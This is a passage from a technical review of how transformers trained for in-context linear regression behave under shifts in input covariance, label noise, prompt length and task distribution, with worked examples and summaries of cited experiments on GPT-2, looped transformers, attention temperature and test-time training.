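The averages are over the covariances, and Γ has a different value for each covariance. Because of the averaging, the layer still uses the same matrix for every prompt.

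For each coordinate, the layer stores a fixed number b, while the coordinate's variance λ changes from prompt to prompt. Given a long prompt, the layer estimates the weight as bλ times the true one, so its squared error is proportional to λ(bλ − 1)². For λ > 0, this is zero only when b = 1/λ. The average error is smallest when b = E[λ²]/E[λ³]. In the example that Zhang and colleagues work out, the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so E[λ²] = 2, E[λ³] = 6 and the layer stores b = 1/3.

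In a given prompt, the estimated weight is λ/3 times the true weight. Since λ is 1 on average, the average prediction for a fixed query is one third of the true value. The estimated weight is correct only when λ is 3. About 95 per cent of the variances are smaller than 3, so the layer's predictions are usually too small in magnitude and occasionally far too large.

Storing b = 1 would make the average prediction correct, but the layer would badly overshoot in the few high-variance prompts. Its error would be 3 times that of always predicting zero, instead of 1/3. Training therefore finds the best fixed matrix, and the remaining relative error of 1/3 persists however long the prompts are. For other distributions of λ, this relative error is 1 − E[λ²]²/(E[λ]E[λ³]), which is zero only if the variance never changes.

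*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* varies the covariance differently, by rotating it at random in each training prompt. This is meant to encourage a general learning method instead of one tailored to a particular covariance. A single matrix that must work equally well for every orientation can only be a multiple of the identity, so one layer performs a plain gradient step. This step doesn't depend on a particular orientation, but, as usual with gradient descent, it makes slow progress in directions where the inputs vary little.

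Larger transformers can gain more from varied training because they can compute part of the correction from the prompt. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 models and d = 20. They trained some models on isotropic inputs and others on inputs with random diagonal covariances whose variances were exponentially distributed, using prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. The test prompts had either isotropic inputs or inputs with random covariances multiplied by c = 1, 4 or 9, which makes the inputs one, two or three times as large.

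The GPT-2 models trained only on isotropic inputs did well on random covariances at c = 1 but failed at c = 4 and c = 9. Training on random covariances improved the results at these higher variances, and longer training prompts helped further, but the models still fell short of OLS, which is unaffected by input scale, at c = 9. On long prompts, one layer of linear attention also trained on random covariances would have errors of about 0.33, 6.3 and 43 at c = 1, 4 and 9.

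In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) extended this to covariance shapes absent from training. They trained transformers to predict both an output and the uncertainty of that prediction. In their varied training, the eight input coordinates were uncorrelated, and each had a random variance between 0 and 2. One test used a variance of 4 for every coordinate. Two others used variances that decreased from 8, as 8/i or more steeply as 8/i² for coordinate i. The last test rotated the 8/i pattern at random, which correlated the coordinates.

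The model with varied training was closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor than a model trained only on isotropic inputs in all four tests, for both outputs and uncertainties. The rotated test is the most informative because no training prompt had correlated inputs. The benefit must therefore extend to some covariances outside the training distribution, but the smaller errors do not show that the model learned a method that works for every covariance.

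### Noisier labels and learned shortcuts

Adding label noise at test time is another way to check whether a model computes its correction from the prompt. Garg and colleagues trained their transformer without label noise, then tested it with noise of variance 1. Its error closely followed that of OLS except near 20 examples, where both errors peaked. OLS has this peak because it fits the noise exactly when there are about as many examples as dimensions, and XᵀX is then nearly singular, so inverting it greatly amplifies the noise. One layer of linear attention doesn't invert any matrix computed from the prompt, and its error would fall without a peak as examples accumulate. The peak is a further sign that the larger model does something like inversion.

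The uncertainty predictions in Liu and colleagues' experiments allow a more direct test, because the correct uncertainty is larger when the noise is heavier. They trained transformers at a noise level of around 1 and tested them at about 0.5, 2 or 4. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior starts with the wrong estimate of the noise but corrects it as it receives more examples. The transformers matched this predictor on prompts like those in training but departed from it when the shift was large. A model trained on 4,096 tasks tended to predict the uncertainty that was correct for the training noise, while one trained on 65,536 tasks stayed closer to the Bayesian predictor.

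They also built a shortcut into the training data. Tasks with only positive weights had noise levels of 0.1–0.3 or 0.5–0.7, and tasks with only negative weights had levels of 0.3–0.5 or 0.7–0.9. A model could therefore narrow down the noise level from the sign of the weights instead of measuring it from the examples. The test prompts swapped the pairing, and a prediction counted as correct if it fell in either of the two ranges now paired with that sign.

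Accuracy on the swapped prompts was 80 per cent at about 20,000 training steps and kept falling after that, while accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. The model's mistakes mostly followed the training pairing. Liu and colleagues measured these results late in the prompt, where the examples alone are enough to estimate the noise, so missing information cannot explain the decline. Testing only on ordinary prompts would not have revealed that further training was making the model less robust.

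### Longer and shorter prompts

The one-layer theory predicts no sudden failure on longer prompts, because the error falls steadily towards its floor. Short prompts are a bigger problem. With isotropic inputs, d = 20 and N = 40, five test examples give an error of 1.9, nearly twice the error of always predicting zero. An average over five examples is noisy, and the layer's stored matrix shrinks it by an amount suited to 40. A layer trained on five-example prompts would have an error of 0.81. The layer trained on 40 needs more than ten examples to beat predicting zero.

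By contrast, the error of Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 models spiked when test prompts were longer than the training prompts. This happened with both kinds of training and both kinds of test covariance. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why the spike was smaller for inputs with higher variance.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model did poorly on prompts longer than those in training because of its position encodings, the vectors that tell a transformer where each item is in the sequence. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so the vectors for positions beyond the longest training prompt keep their random starting values. They did not test this explanation, but they note that *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* had found better performance on long prompts without position encodings.

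In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained models on prompts of 1 to 44 examples and evaluated them on prompts of up to 100. The models' uncertainty predictions became much worse after 44 examples with GPT-2's built-in positional encodings, but stayed close to Bayes-optimal without any encodings.

In two further versions, they kept the encodings but started the position count at a random number in each training prompt. Training therefore included encodings for later positions without using longer prompts. Performance improved markedly at the positions whose encodings had occurred in training, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar encodings, rather than the number of examples itself, caused most of the failure. However, they measured predicted uncertainty, so the results only indirectly support the same explanation for Zhang and colleagues' regression errors.

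Liu and colleagues also trained models on prompts of 45 to 100 examples and tested them on shorter ones. Models without encodings did better than those with them, but still deteriorated below about 20 examples. One possible reason is that a few examples leave the task vector uncertain, so a good predictor has to rely on its prior, and a model trained on prompts with at least 45 examples in eight dimensions gets little practice at that.

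## How depth, looping, softmax and test-time training change robustness

A single linear-attention layer stores one inverse covariance matrix, so it can be right for only one input covariance. With several layers, later layers can reduce the error left by earlier ones, and that error depends on the prompt's own covariance.

Suppose every layer takes a plain gradient step of size 1/4. After each step, the model subtracts from every label the part that its estimate already explains, and the next layer works on what remains. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, each step multiplies the error in the estimated weight by 1 − λ/4. For the task vector (2, −1) and a long prompt, the estimates are:

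| Steps | Input variances 4 and 1 | Input variances 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −0.25) | (0.5, −1) |
| 2 | (2, −0.44) | (0.88, −1) |
| 3 | (2, −0.58) | (1.16, −1) |
| 10 | (2, −0.94) | (1.89, −1) |

The same weights approach the right answer on both prompts, whereas the trained single layer gives (0.5, −4) on the second. Fu and colleagues' results on randomly oriented covariances suggest that a full transformer also adapts to each prompt.

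In this example, repeated steps shrink the error only if λ is between 0 and 8. Above 8, the error grows with every step. Tripling the first input coordinate raises its variance, λ, from 4 to 36, and three steps then multiply the error in its weight by −512.

Layers can also take steps of different sizes. With step sizes of 1/4 and 1, two layers leave a fraction (1 − λ/4)(1 − λ) of the error at variance λ. This is zero at variances 4 and 1, so the model solves both prompts in the table exactly. But it has in effect stored the inverses of two variances instead of one. At a variance of 2.5 it leaves 56 per cent of the error, whereas two steps of size 1/4 leave 14 per cent.

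### Separate and shared weights

*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) compares multilayer transformers, in which each layer has its own weights, with looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Both use linear attention, and the labels have no noise. The eigenvalues of each prompt's input covariance lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, and κ now stands for the ratio of the maximum to the minimum. In the robustness theorems, the layers update only the labels, not the inputs, so each layer is a preconditioned gradient step.

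Their negative result generalises the two-layer example. If there are as many training covariances as layers, each layer can store the inverse of a different covariance. On every training prompt, the layer with the matching inverse then removes the error completely. The training loss is therefore zero, so these weights are a global minimum.

In the theorem, all but one of the training covariances have eigenvalues near the bottom of the range, and the other has eigenvalues at the top. Suppose the range is 1 to 10, the model has six layers, and a test prompt has variance 8 in every direction. The layer for the top covariance leaves a fifth of the error, but each of the other five at least triples it. The squared error is at least 2,400 times that of always predicting zero, even though 8 is well inside the range. If one test prompt in 2,400 were like this, the average error would be as bad as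 predicting zero. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore describe ordinary multilayer transformers as vulnerable to shifts that are exponentially small in the number of layers.

The theorem shows that a fragile minimum exists for one unusually sparse training distribution. It does not show that gradient descent would find this minimum, or that a similar one exists when training includes many more covariances than the model has layers.

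The positive result for looped models requires a "right-spread-out" training distribution, in which, for every direction, at least a fraction ε of the training prompts have a variance in that direction within a small margin of the maximum. A looped model has only one matrix, so it can't assign a different covariance to each layer. If its step were too large for the highest variances, the error on those prompts would grow with every loop. The condition guarantees enough such prompts that the training loss would then be very large, which rules out such a step. A step small enough for the highest variance is also safe for lower ones, so the model converges on those too, even if they never occurred in training.

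More exactly, the theorem concerns the looped model with the lowest training loss among those whose matrix has an inverse with eigenvalues in the allowed range. The test covariances can have any distribution, provided that their eigenvalues stay slightly below the maximum. For any tolerance up to ε, the proof bounds the test error by the larger of that tolerance and

d(1 − 1/κ)^L,

where L is the number of loops and always predicting zero scores d. The gap that the test eigenvalues must keep below the maximum narrows as L increases, until only the margin in the condition remains. The sparse training distribution in the negative theorem is itself right-spread-out, so the difference between the two results comes from sharing the weights, not from better data.

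When input variance exceeds the training range, looping can be far worse than a single layer. Suppose the step size is the inverse of the highest variance in training. If inputs in that direction double in size, their variance quadruples, and each loop multiplies the error there by −3. Ten loops multiply the squared error by about 3.5 billion, compared with 9 for one step.

No fixed number of linear-attention layers avoids this problem entirely. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that for any L layers that update only the labels, some scaling factor between 1 and 36L² makes the prediction wrong by at least a quarter. This is because the prediction is a polynomial in the scaling factor that equals zero when the factor is zero, and such a polynomial cannot stay close to a constant over a wide range.

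Gatmiry and colleagues also trained small models with ten input dimensions and 20 examples per prompt. Each covariance was the identity multiplied by a factor between 1 and 8. The models were trained on two to nine such factors, then tested on factors up to 0.5 away from those. Looped models were more robust in every case, especially with only two training covariances. These experiments again used linear attention that updates only the labels, so they support the theorems but don't extend them to full transformers. Gatmiry and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which looped transformers generalised better on several kinds of in-context problem.

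Another advantage of repeated steps is that, when the labels contain no noise, the size of the leftover labels shows whether the steps have converged. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that once the leftover labels are small enough, the prediction for the query must also be accurate, though the guarantee is weaker the more unusual the query is relative to the examples. A model could therefore stop early on an easy prompt.

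### The cost in steps

To be robust, the looped model needs a number of loops L that grows in proportion to κ, because otherwise the factor (1 − 1/κ)^L does not become small. If each layer has its own step size, the number of layers need only grow with √κ. Chebyshev polynomials give step sizes that keep the leftover error small across the whole range of eigenvalues. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that layers that update only the labels cannot do fundamentally better than this.

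Separate weights can therefore be robust, since a good choice of them handles every covariance in the range with far fewer layers than looping needs. But a low training loss does not guarantee that training has found such weights.

If the layers can also transform the inputs, they can use Newton's iteration, whose step count grows only with log κ. Gatmiry and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. In Fu and colleagues' construction, every Newton step uses the same weights, so a looped model with eight additional layers can run the iteration. But the robustness theorem for looped models does not cover this version.

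The table shows how many steps each method needs to reduce the error to 1 per cent in every direction when κ = 100. Each method uses the best step sizes, except Newton, which starts from the best multiple of the identity.

| Method | Growth with κ | Steps for κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps of one size | κ | 231 |
| Gradient steps of different sizes | √κ | 27 |
| Newton's iteration | log κ | 8 |

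### Softmax and attention temperature

Replacing linear attention with softmax does not by itself remove the dependence on the training covariance Λ. Suppose one softmax layer stores Λ⁻¹, and the test inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Λ′. Softmax weights each input x_i in proportion to exp(x_iᵀΛ⁻¹x_query), which moves the mean of the inputs from zero to Λ′Λ⁻¹x_query. On a long enough prompt, the layer therefore predicts x_query · Λ⁻¹Λ′w, as the linear layer does.

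Softmax attention does have a setting that users can change without retraining. The attention temperature T divides the scores before the softmax, so a higher temperature spreads attention more evenly over the prompt. It is unrelated to the sampling temperature that controls how random a language model's output is. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* derives the best T for a simplified layer. In place of softmax, the layer uses a first-order approximation for small scores, which gives position i in a prompt with M positions the weight

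1/M + (score_i − average score)/(MT).

These weights sum to 1, as in softmax, but can be negative. Subtracting the average score has the same effect as centring the inputs, so a shift in the inputs' mean does no harm, although it causes large errors in plain linear attention.

In the approximate model, the temperature simply divides the estimated task vector. The error has the form a/T² − b/T + c, where a, b and c depend on the weights and the test distribution, so the best temperature is 2a/b. If the model is set up for isotropic inputs and tasks of variance 1, and the test inputs have variance s, the test tasks have variance t, and the labels have noise σ², this is approximately

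T = s + (sd + σ²/t)/M.

On long prompts, the best temperature is s. For example, doubling the inputs makes s equal to 4, and dividing the estimate by 4 exactly corrects the error. The noise level and the task variance affect the best temperature only on shorter prompts.

Changing the temperature scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so it cannot correct their relative sizes. When the input variances in the running example swap from 4 and 1 to 1 and 4, the best temperature is 3.94. It reduces the error from 7.3 to 0.18, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. But even with more examples, the layer would still recover only 6 per cent of the first weight and predict −1.65 instead of 4 for the query (3, 2).

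The paper reports that, in simulations with 50 input dimensions, the best temperature restored near-Bayes-optimal performance after a change in the input covariance. It also found that the effects of changes in the tasks and the noise faded as prompts grew longer.

Part of the gain on short prompts is unrelated to distribution shift. The paper sets the model's weights with a formula instead of training them, and the formula leaves out most of the shrinkage that training would have produced. When the prompt has as many examples as dimensions, the best temperature is about 2 even if the test distribution matches the training distribution, and using it halves the error.

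The exact formula requires knowledge of the test distribution. For language models, *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* instead uses a rule of thumb that sets the temperature in proportion to the variance of the attention scores divided by their mean. The paper tested this on Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, using science questions and prompts in which some examples were noisy, meaning they had wrong but related answers. One test varied the number of examples while keeping 60 per cent of them noisy, and the other varied the share of noisy examples in a prompt of six. Adjusting the temperature improved the exact-match score in both tests, and the best temperature rose with the noise, as the theory predicts. The main text shows these gains only in plots, without numerical values.

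The Llama experiment tested a full transformer, but only on noisy labels. The argument that adjusting the temperature helps with changed inputs relies mainly on the approximate model. That approximation fails when scores are large and attention concentrates on a few positions, as in Naim and colleagues' tests with large queries, where flattening the attention did not restore accuracy.

Results from linear attention can also be misleading about the effect of prompt length. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts with labels of 0 or 1, where w·x determines the probability of a 1. Its model uses linear attention and applies softmax only at the end, to turn the final score into a probability. Part of the noise in this score comes from the M examples in the test prompt and falls as 1/M. Another part comes from the limited number of training prompts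 and does not depend on M. Longer test prompts therefore always reduce the error in this model.

Rysmakhanov and colleagues call this an artifact of linear attention, which averages over the prompt, and they leave open whether it holds for other architectures. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not hold for GPT-2 models, whose error rose once prompts exceeded the training length. In other experiments by Rysmakhanov and colleagues, the behavior of standard softmax attention was qualitatively related to that of the linear model, even outside the conditions their theory assumes. This gives some support for using linear attention as a guide, but not for its prediction that longer prompts always help.

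### Test-time training

Test-time training updates the weights on labelled examples from the test task before the model answers the query, so it is not strictly in-context learning. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single gradient step on one layer of linear attention. The step trains the model to predict the labels of q examples, given another M labelled examples in the prompt. The inputs have the same distribution as in pretraining, so the theory covers changes in the task but not in the input covariance.

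Suppose inputs and pretraining tasks are isotropic, labels have no noise, and pretraining also used M examples per prompt. When M and d are large, the relative error before the update is about d/(M + d). The best step reduces it by about

(q/(q + d)) · (d/(M + d))³.

If M = d, the error starts at 0.5, falls to 0.44 with q = d, and cannot go below 0.375. The step adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, so it can correct only one direction. The rest of the stored matrix still contains sampling error from all the other directions.

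Starting from zero weights avoids this leftover error. The step then stores an estimate of the task vector in the weights, and the error is about d/(q + d). With M = d, the error is 0.5 for q = d and 0.2 for q = 4d, compared with 0.40 from the pretrained start at q = 4d. The pretrained weights are the better starting point only when q/d is below (M/d + 1)²/(M/d + 2), which is 4/3 when M = d.

Without a shift, though, the extra examples reduce error more in the prompt than as practice queries for test-time training. A layer pretrained for prompts of 2d examples has an error of about 0.33, compared with 0.44 when d examples are in the prompt and d are practice queries. Test-time training does allow shorter prompts in this setting.

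The case for an update is stronger when the test task differs from the pretraining tasks. Let G be the matrix by which the layer multiplies the average of y_i x_i. The error before the update has two parts: the mismatch m = ‖w − Gw‖², which would remain on an infinitely long prompt, and the sampling error e. Gozeten and colleagues show that the best step reduces the total by about

(q/(q + d)) · m²/(m + e).

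For a stored matrix of a given size, the gain therefore grows with the mismatch. If the pretraining tasks never varied in the direction of w, then Gw = 0 and the pretrained layer is worse than predicting zero. Longer prompts do not fix this, and starting from zero weights is better for any q. If the pretraining tasks varied only in the direction of w, the pretrained start is always better in the high-dimensional limit. These results assume the best step size, which depends on the unknown test task.

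Gozeten and colleagues also measured the effect on a full GPT-2 transformer, with d = 60, 40 examples in the prompt and slightly noisy labels. The pretraining tasks had variance 0.1 in 25 directions, 0.5 in ten and 1 in the other 25, and the test tasks reversed this order. As q rose from 64 to 512, a randomly initialised model overtook the pretrained one, which is the crossover that the theory predicts.

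Their other experiment used TabPFN v2, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table and normally takes the whole set of labelled rows as its prompt. With test-time training, 200 examples in the prompt gave almost the same accuracy as 1,000 without it. According to the abstract, test-time training reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of three to five. However, the updates used 1,000 labelled examples, divided into groups the size of the prompt, with 50 training iterations for each group. Test-time training therefore shortens the prompt, which reduces the compute needed for each later prediction, but it does not reduce the number of labels a user has to collect.

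## Changes in the tasks and the role of task covariance

Two findings about task shift appear to conflict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a trained linear-attention layer tolerates such shifts easily. If the training and test prompts are long enough, its prediction approaches x_query · w for any task vector w, even one that was very unlikely in training. But in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (ICLR 2026), Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues find that the error of almost the same model depends heavily on how well the test tasks match the training tasks.

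Both results are correct but rest on different assumptions. Zhang and colleagues train on isotropic tasks and let the training prompts become long while the dimension stays fixed. If the inputs are also isotropic, either condition alone makes the direction of a test task irrelevant. Letey and colleagues drop both conditions, so their training tasks can favour some directions and their prompts are only a few times longer than the dimension.

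### The preconditioner for uneven tasks

Suppose the inputs are isotropic with variance 1, and the task vectors have mean zero and covariance C. One layer of linear attention computes h, the average of y_i x_i over the prompt, and multiplies it by a stored matrix A (the product vA in the earlier notation). The result, Ah, is the layer's estimate of the task vector.

Training looks for the A that makes Ah as close as possible to w on average. This amounts to a linear regression of w on h, so the solution is

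A = E[w hᵀ] · E[h hᵀ]⁻¹.

The first average is C, because h equals w when averaged over the inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the second average is (1 + 1/N)C plus a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives

A = C[(1 + 1/N)C + ((tr C + σ²)/N) I]⁻¹.

The identity term represents sampling error. Every label contains contributions from all the coordinates of w, plus noise. When the layer estimates one coordinate, the contributions of the others cancel only partly over N examples. This error is equally large in every direction, whereas the signal is not. In a direction where the tasks have variance c, the layer recovers the share

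c / ((1 + 1/N)c + (tr C + σ²)/N)

of the task vector. The smaller c is, the more the layer shrinks its estimate. For C = I without noise, the formula reduces to the isotropic rule, which recovers N/(N + d + 1) in every direction.

In a two-dimensional example without noise, the training tasks have variance 1.9 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. With N = 20, the layer recovers about 91 per cent of a task along the first direction but only 49 per cent of one along the second. The table gives the squared error for a test task of length 1 along each direction when the test prompt is unlimited.

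| Task variances in training | N | Error, first direction | Error, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 20 | 0.009 | 0.26 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |

Training on the uneven tasks halves the error in the common direction and multiplies it by 15 in the rare one, compared with isotropic training. Longer training prompts can correct this, but longer test prompts cannot. The layer recovers half of a task along a given direction when the training prompt length N is about (tr C + σ²)/c, where c is the variance along that direction, so a direction with a tenth of the variance needs training prompts ten times as long. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion holds in the limit where N is large enough for every direction.

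The stronger shrinkage is still the best choice for the tasks the layer trained on. With 20 examples in the test prompt, the layer trained on variances 1.9 and 0.1 has an error of 0.114 on new tasks from the same distribution, compared with 0.130 for the layer trained on isotropic tasks. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the test tasks swap the two variances, the first layer's error rises to 0.316, while the second layer's stays at 0.130.

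Changing the length of the task vectors is harmless by comparison. The layer's prediction is proportional to the labels, so without noise, tripling every task vector triples both the prediction and the right answer, and the relative error stays the same. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained did well on scaled task vectors, but these tests were therefore fairly easy. Their training tasks were also isotropic, so there were no rare directions to test.

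### Uneven inputs and correlated tasks

In *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024) prove a version of this formula for any input covariance Λ, in which the shrinkage depends on the matrix Λ^½ C Λ^½. If Λ and C are both diagonal, each diagonal entry of this matrix is the input variance times the task variance in one direction, which is what that direction contributes to the variance of the labels. The layer therefore shrinks a weight more when few tasks use its direction or when the inputs hardly vary along it. This is why, in the earlier example with isotropic tasks and input variances of 4 and 1, the layer recovered 95 per cent of the first weight and 87 per cent of the second.

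The general formula also explains why Mahankali and colleagues, who drew tasks with covariance Λ⁻¹, found a preconditioner proportional to Λ⁻¹. With that choice, every direction contributes equally to the labels, so shrinking one more than another has no benefit.

Li and colleagues tested the formula by training one-layer models with d = 20 on noiseless tasks in which every pair of coordinates had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They trained more than 20 models from different starting points and kept the best result. The errors matched the predicted minimum, but this doesn't show that a typical training run reaches it.

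At a correlation of 0.9, one direction has a task variance of 18.1 and each of the other 19 has a variance of 0.1. With 20 examples per prompt, the formula gives an error of 0.17 on tasks like those in training, compared with 0.51 for a layer trained and tested on isotropic tasks. The error is lower because a single number describes most of each correlated task, and 20 examples are enough to estimate that number fairly well. But the layer recovers only 9 per cent of a task along any of the other 19 directions, compared with 49 per cent for a layer trained on isotropic tasks.

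Li and colleagues also adapted a trained layer to a new task covariance using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. When the old and new covariances share their main directions, an addition of rank r can correct the shrinkage in r directions. In one experiment, they adapted a layer trained on isotropic tasks in 20 dimensions to tasks whose variance halved from each direction to the next. With 20-example prompts, the layer's error on the new tasks was 0.51 before adaptation. Correcting the two most important directions lowered it to 0.40, and correcting all 20 lowered it to 0.23, so the first two gave about 40% of the possible gain. Unlike in-context learning, LoRA requires training on the new tasks.

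### The exact error with limited training data

The formula for A assumes unlimited training data. Letey and colleagues instead fit the layer to B training prompts that use only k distinct tasks, drawn from a Gaussian with covariance C_train. The test tasks are new and have covariance C_test. The inputs are isotropic throughout.

Their theory describes the limit in which d, N, B and k all go to infinity while three ratios stay fixed:

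- N/d, the number of examples in a training prompt per unknown weight
- B/d², the number of training prompts per entry of the stored matrix
- k/d, the number of distinct training tasks per dimension

For example, in 120 dimensions, ratios of N/d = 2 and B/d² = 4 mean 240 examples per prompt and 57,600 prompts. Fixing these ratios keeps both examples and prompts scarce as d grows, whereas Zhang and colleagues' limit removes the scarcity. In high dimensions, random differences between training sets also average out, so the error has an exact formula.

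The error is the sum of two terms. Letey and colleagues call the first the scalar term because it depends on C_test only through its trace, the total variance of the test tasks. This term includes the label noise and the sampling error from the M examples in the test prompt. The second term, tr(C_test H), measures misalignment between the training and test tasks, where H depends only on the training set-up. M appears only in the first term, so a longer test prompt always reduces the error but leaves the misalignment term unchanged.

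When there are more than d² training prompts, H can be written in the report's notation as

H = δ²(R + δI)⁻² + q(R + δI)⁻¹.

R is the covariance of the k tasks actually used in training, and it approaches C_train as k grows. The theory replaces the two inverse matrices with their high-dimensional limits, which depend only on C_train, k/d and δ.

The number δ = (tr C_train + σ²)/N is the sampling error from the formula for A. In a direction where the training tasks have variance r, the matrix (R + δI)⁻¹ has the value 1/(r + δ). This value is largest where the tasks vary little compared with the sampling error.

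The first part of H is the square of the share of the task that the layer fails to recover. That share is δ/(r + δ) in each direction. This is the same error as in the two-dimensional example, but without the 1/N correction, which disappears in high dimensions.

The second part comes from having too few training prompts. Fitting d² matrix entries to B prompts leaves error in the entries, and this error is largest in directions where the prompts carried little signal. The factor q is d/B times the layer's error on its own training tasks, so this part vanishes as B grows.

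With fewer than d² prompts, many matrices fit the training prompts perfectly, and the theory uses the smallest of them. This has much the same effect as more sampling error. It increases δ and adds a further correction to H.

The formula accounts for both sides of the apparent conflict. If C_train is a multiple of the identity, so is H, and all test covariances with the same trace give the same error, even when prompts are short. If the training tasks are uneven but N and B are very large, δ and q approach zero, and the misalignment term disappears as long as the sampled tasks cover every direction. Task shift increases error when the training tasks are uneven and the data are too limited to compensate for the unevenness.

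### When more training tasks make things worse

Letey and colleagues compared the formula with simulations in 120 dimensions. The variance of the training tasks fell in equal steps from the strongest direction to the weakest. The test tasks had the same total variance and came either from the training distribution or from a single direction. The predicted errors matched the simulated ones. But the simulations solved directly for the best-fitting weights of the simplified layer instead of training an attention layer step by step, so they mainly test the high-dimensional approximation.

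With this simulation's settings (N/d = 2, B/d² = 4 and label noise equal to 1 per cent of the signal), the formula gives the following errors. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.01.

| Test tasks | Very few training tasks | k = d | Unlimited training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the strongest direction | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| From the training distribution | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
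| Along the weakest direction | 1.02 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

More training tasks help in the first two rows and hurt in the third, where the layer ends up worse than a model that always predicts zero.

With very few training tasks, the layer learns to respond only along the few directions those tasks span. A new task has almost no component along them, so the layer predicts nearly zero and its error is about 1 for any test tasks. With unlimited training tasks, the layer responds along all the directions that matter in training. A test task along the weakest direction has no signal in those directions, so the responses there contain only sampling error. Along the weakest direction, the layer recovers just 3 per cent of the task.

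Of the final error of 1.39, 0.94 comes from the unrecovered part of the task, 0.24 from sampling error in the test prompt, 0.20 from errors in the fitted matrix, and 0.01 from label noise. The extra training tasks barely reduce the error from the unrecovered part, and they increase the sampling and matrix errors. Letey and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between specialisation and generalisation, in which the alignment of the tasks determines whether greater task diversity helps. This trade-off is separate from the memorisation threshold, which is the number of tasks at which a model stops relying on its particular training tasks. The error in the third row rises even though the model is becoming less dependent on individual tasks.

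### The easiest test tasks

The table also shows that a shift in the tasks can lower the error. Tasks confined to the strongest direction have an error of 0.33, compared with 0.41 for new tasks from the training distribution.

This follows because the misalignment term is a weighted sum of the test variances, with weights from H. If the total variance is fixed, the sum is smallest when all of it lies in the direction with the smallest weight. That is the direction in which the training tasks vary most, because the weights in H decrease as the variances in C_train increase.

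If the variances of the test tasks are fixed but their directions can rotate, the misalignment is lowest when the test tasks vary most in the directions where the training tasks do, and highest when that order of directions is exactly reversed. In the two-dimensional example with 20-example prompts, the error was 0.114 at the first extreme and 0.316 at the second. It was 0.215 when the test tasks were rotated by 45 degrees, halfway between the two.

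The distance between the training and test distributions does not reflect this asymmetry. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* bounds the error using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is compatible with the exact theory because it is only an upper limit, but moving the test tasks towards the strongest training direction increases the distance while reducing the error.

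Letey and colleagues prove only part of their theory. When there are more than d² training prompts, they prove that the weights in H run in the opposite order to the training variances. For fewer prompts they conjecture this from numerical checks, so the result about the easiest test tasks is also a conjecture there. Their error formula relies on random-matrix arguments from earlier work on isotropic tasks. They extend the calculation to uneven tasks without proving the error bounds again, and they describe one step as heuristic. The formula's match with the simulations makes a serious mistake unlikely.

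### Alignment in a softmax transformer

The layer in this theory is much simpler than a full transformer, so Letey and colleagues also trained a model with two softmax attention layers, each followed by a small neural network. It had 20 input dimensions, 40 examples per prompt and 1,600 training prompts. The variance of the training tasks in the jth direction was proportional to j^−0.9. Some test sets used a different exponent, while others divided the variance equally among the few strongest directions.

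Of four measures of how well the test tasks matched the training tasks, the misalignment term tr(C_test H) best predicted how the test sets ranked by the transformer's error. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.99, where 1 means that the measure puts all the test sets in the right order. A simpler version with only the matrix (R + δI)⁻¹ scored 0.98, and tr(C_test C_train⁻¹), which ignores the limits on the training data, scored 0.96. Centered kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between two matrices, scored only 0.39.

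The low score of centered kernel alignment is unsurprising, because the measure is symmetric in the two matrices. It therefore gives a low similarity to a test set concentrated on the strongest training directions, even though such a set is easy.

The experiment is good evidence that the relative size of the variances matters outside linear attention, but weaker evidence for the exact form of H, since the other two covariance measures predicted almost as well. In the linear model, tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) was a clearly worse predictor than tr(C_test H), so the extra detail in H may matter less in the transformer.

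Rank correlations also do not measure how much the errors differed. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions and this little noise, OLS would have an error of about 0.02 on every test set, so a transformer that had learned OLS would show almost no effect of alignment. Garg and colleagues' model came close to OLS after training on about 32 million tasks, 20,000 times as many prompts as this transformer had. Alignment may matter mostly for models with too little capacity or training data to learn a general regression method.

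### When to train on different tasks from the test

Letey and colleagues show that training on the test distribution is not always best, even when that distribution is known. In their example, the training and test variances both follow power laws in 100 dimensions, with N = d, B = 4d² and a test exponent of 0.9. When k is small, a larger training exponent, which concentrates the tasks on fewer directions, gives a lower error on the same test tasks. The benefit shrinks as k grows, and too large an exponent increases the error because training then covers too little of what the test requires.

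A simpler case shows why. Suppose a tenth of the directions are strong and contain 55 per cent of the variance of the test tasks, while the remaining 45 per cent is spread evenly over the other directions. For the same N/d, B/d² and noise as in the power-law example, the formula gives these errors on the test tasks:

| Share of training variance in the strong directions | k = d/5 | Unlimited training tasks |
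|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent, as in the test | 0.80 | 0.53 |
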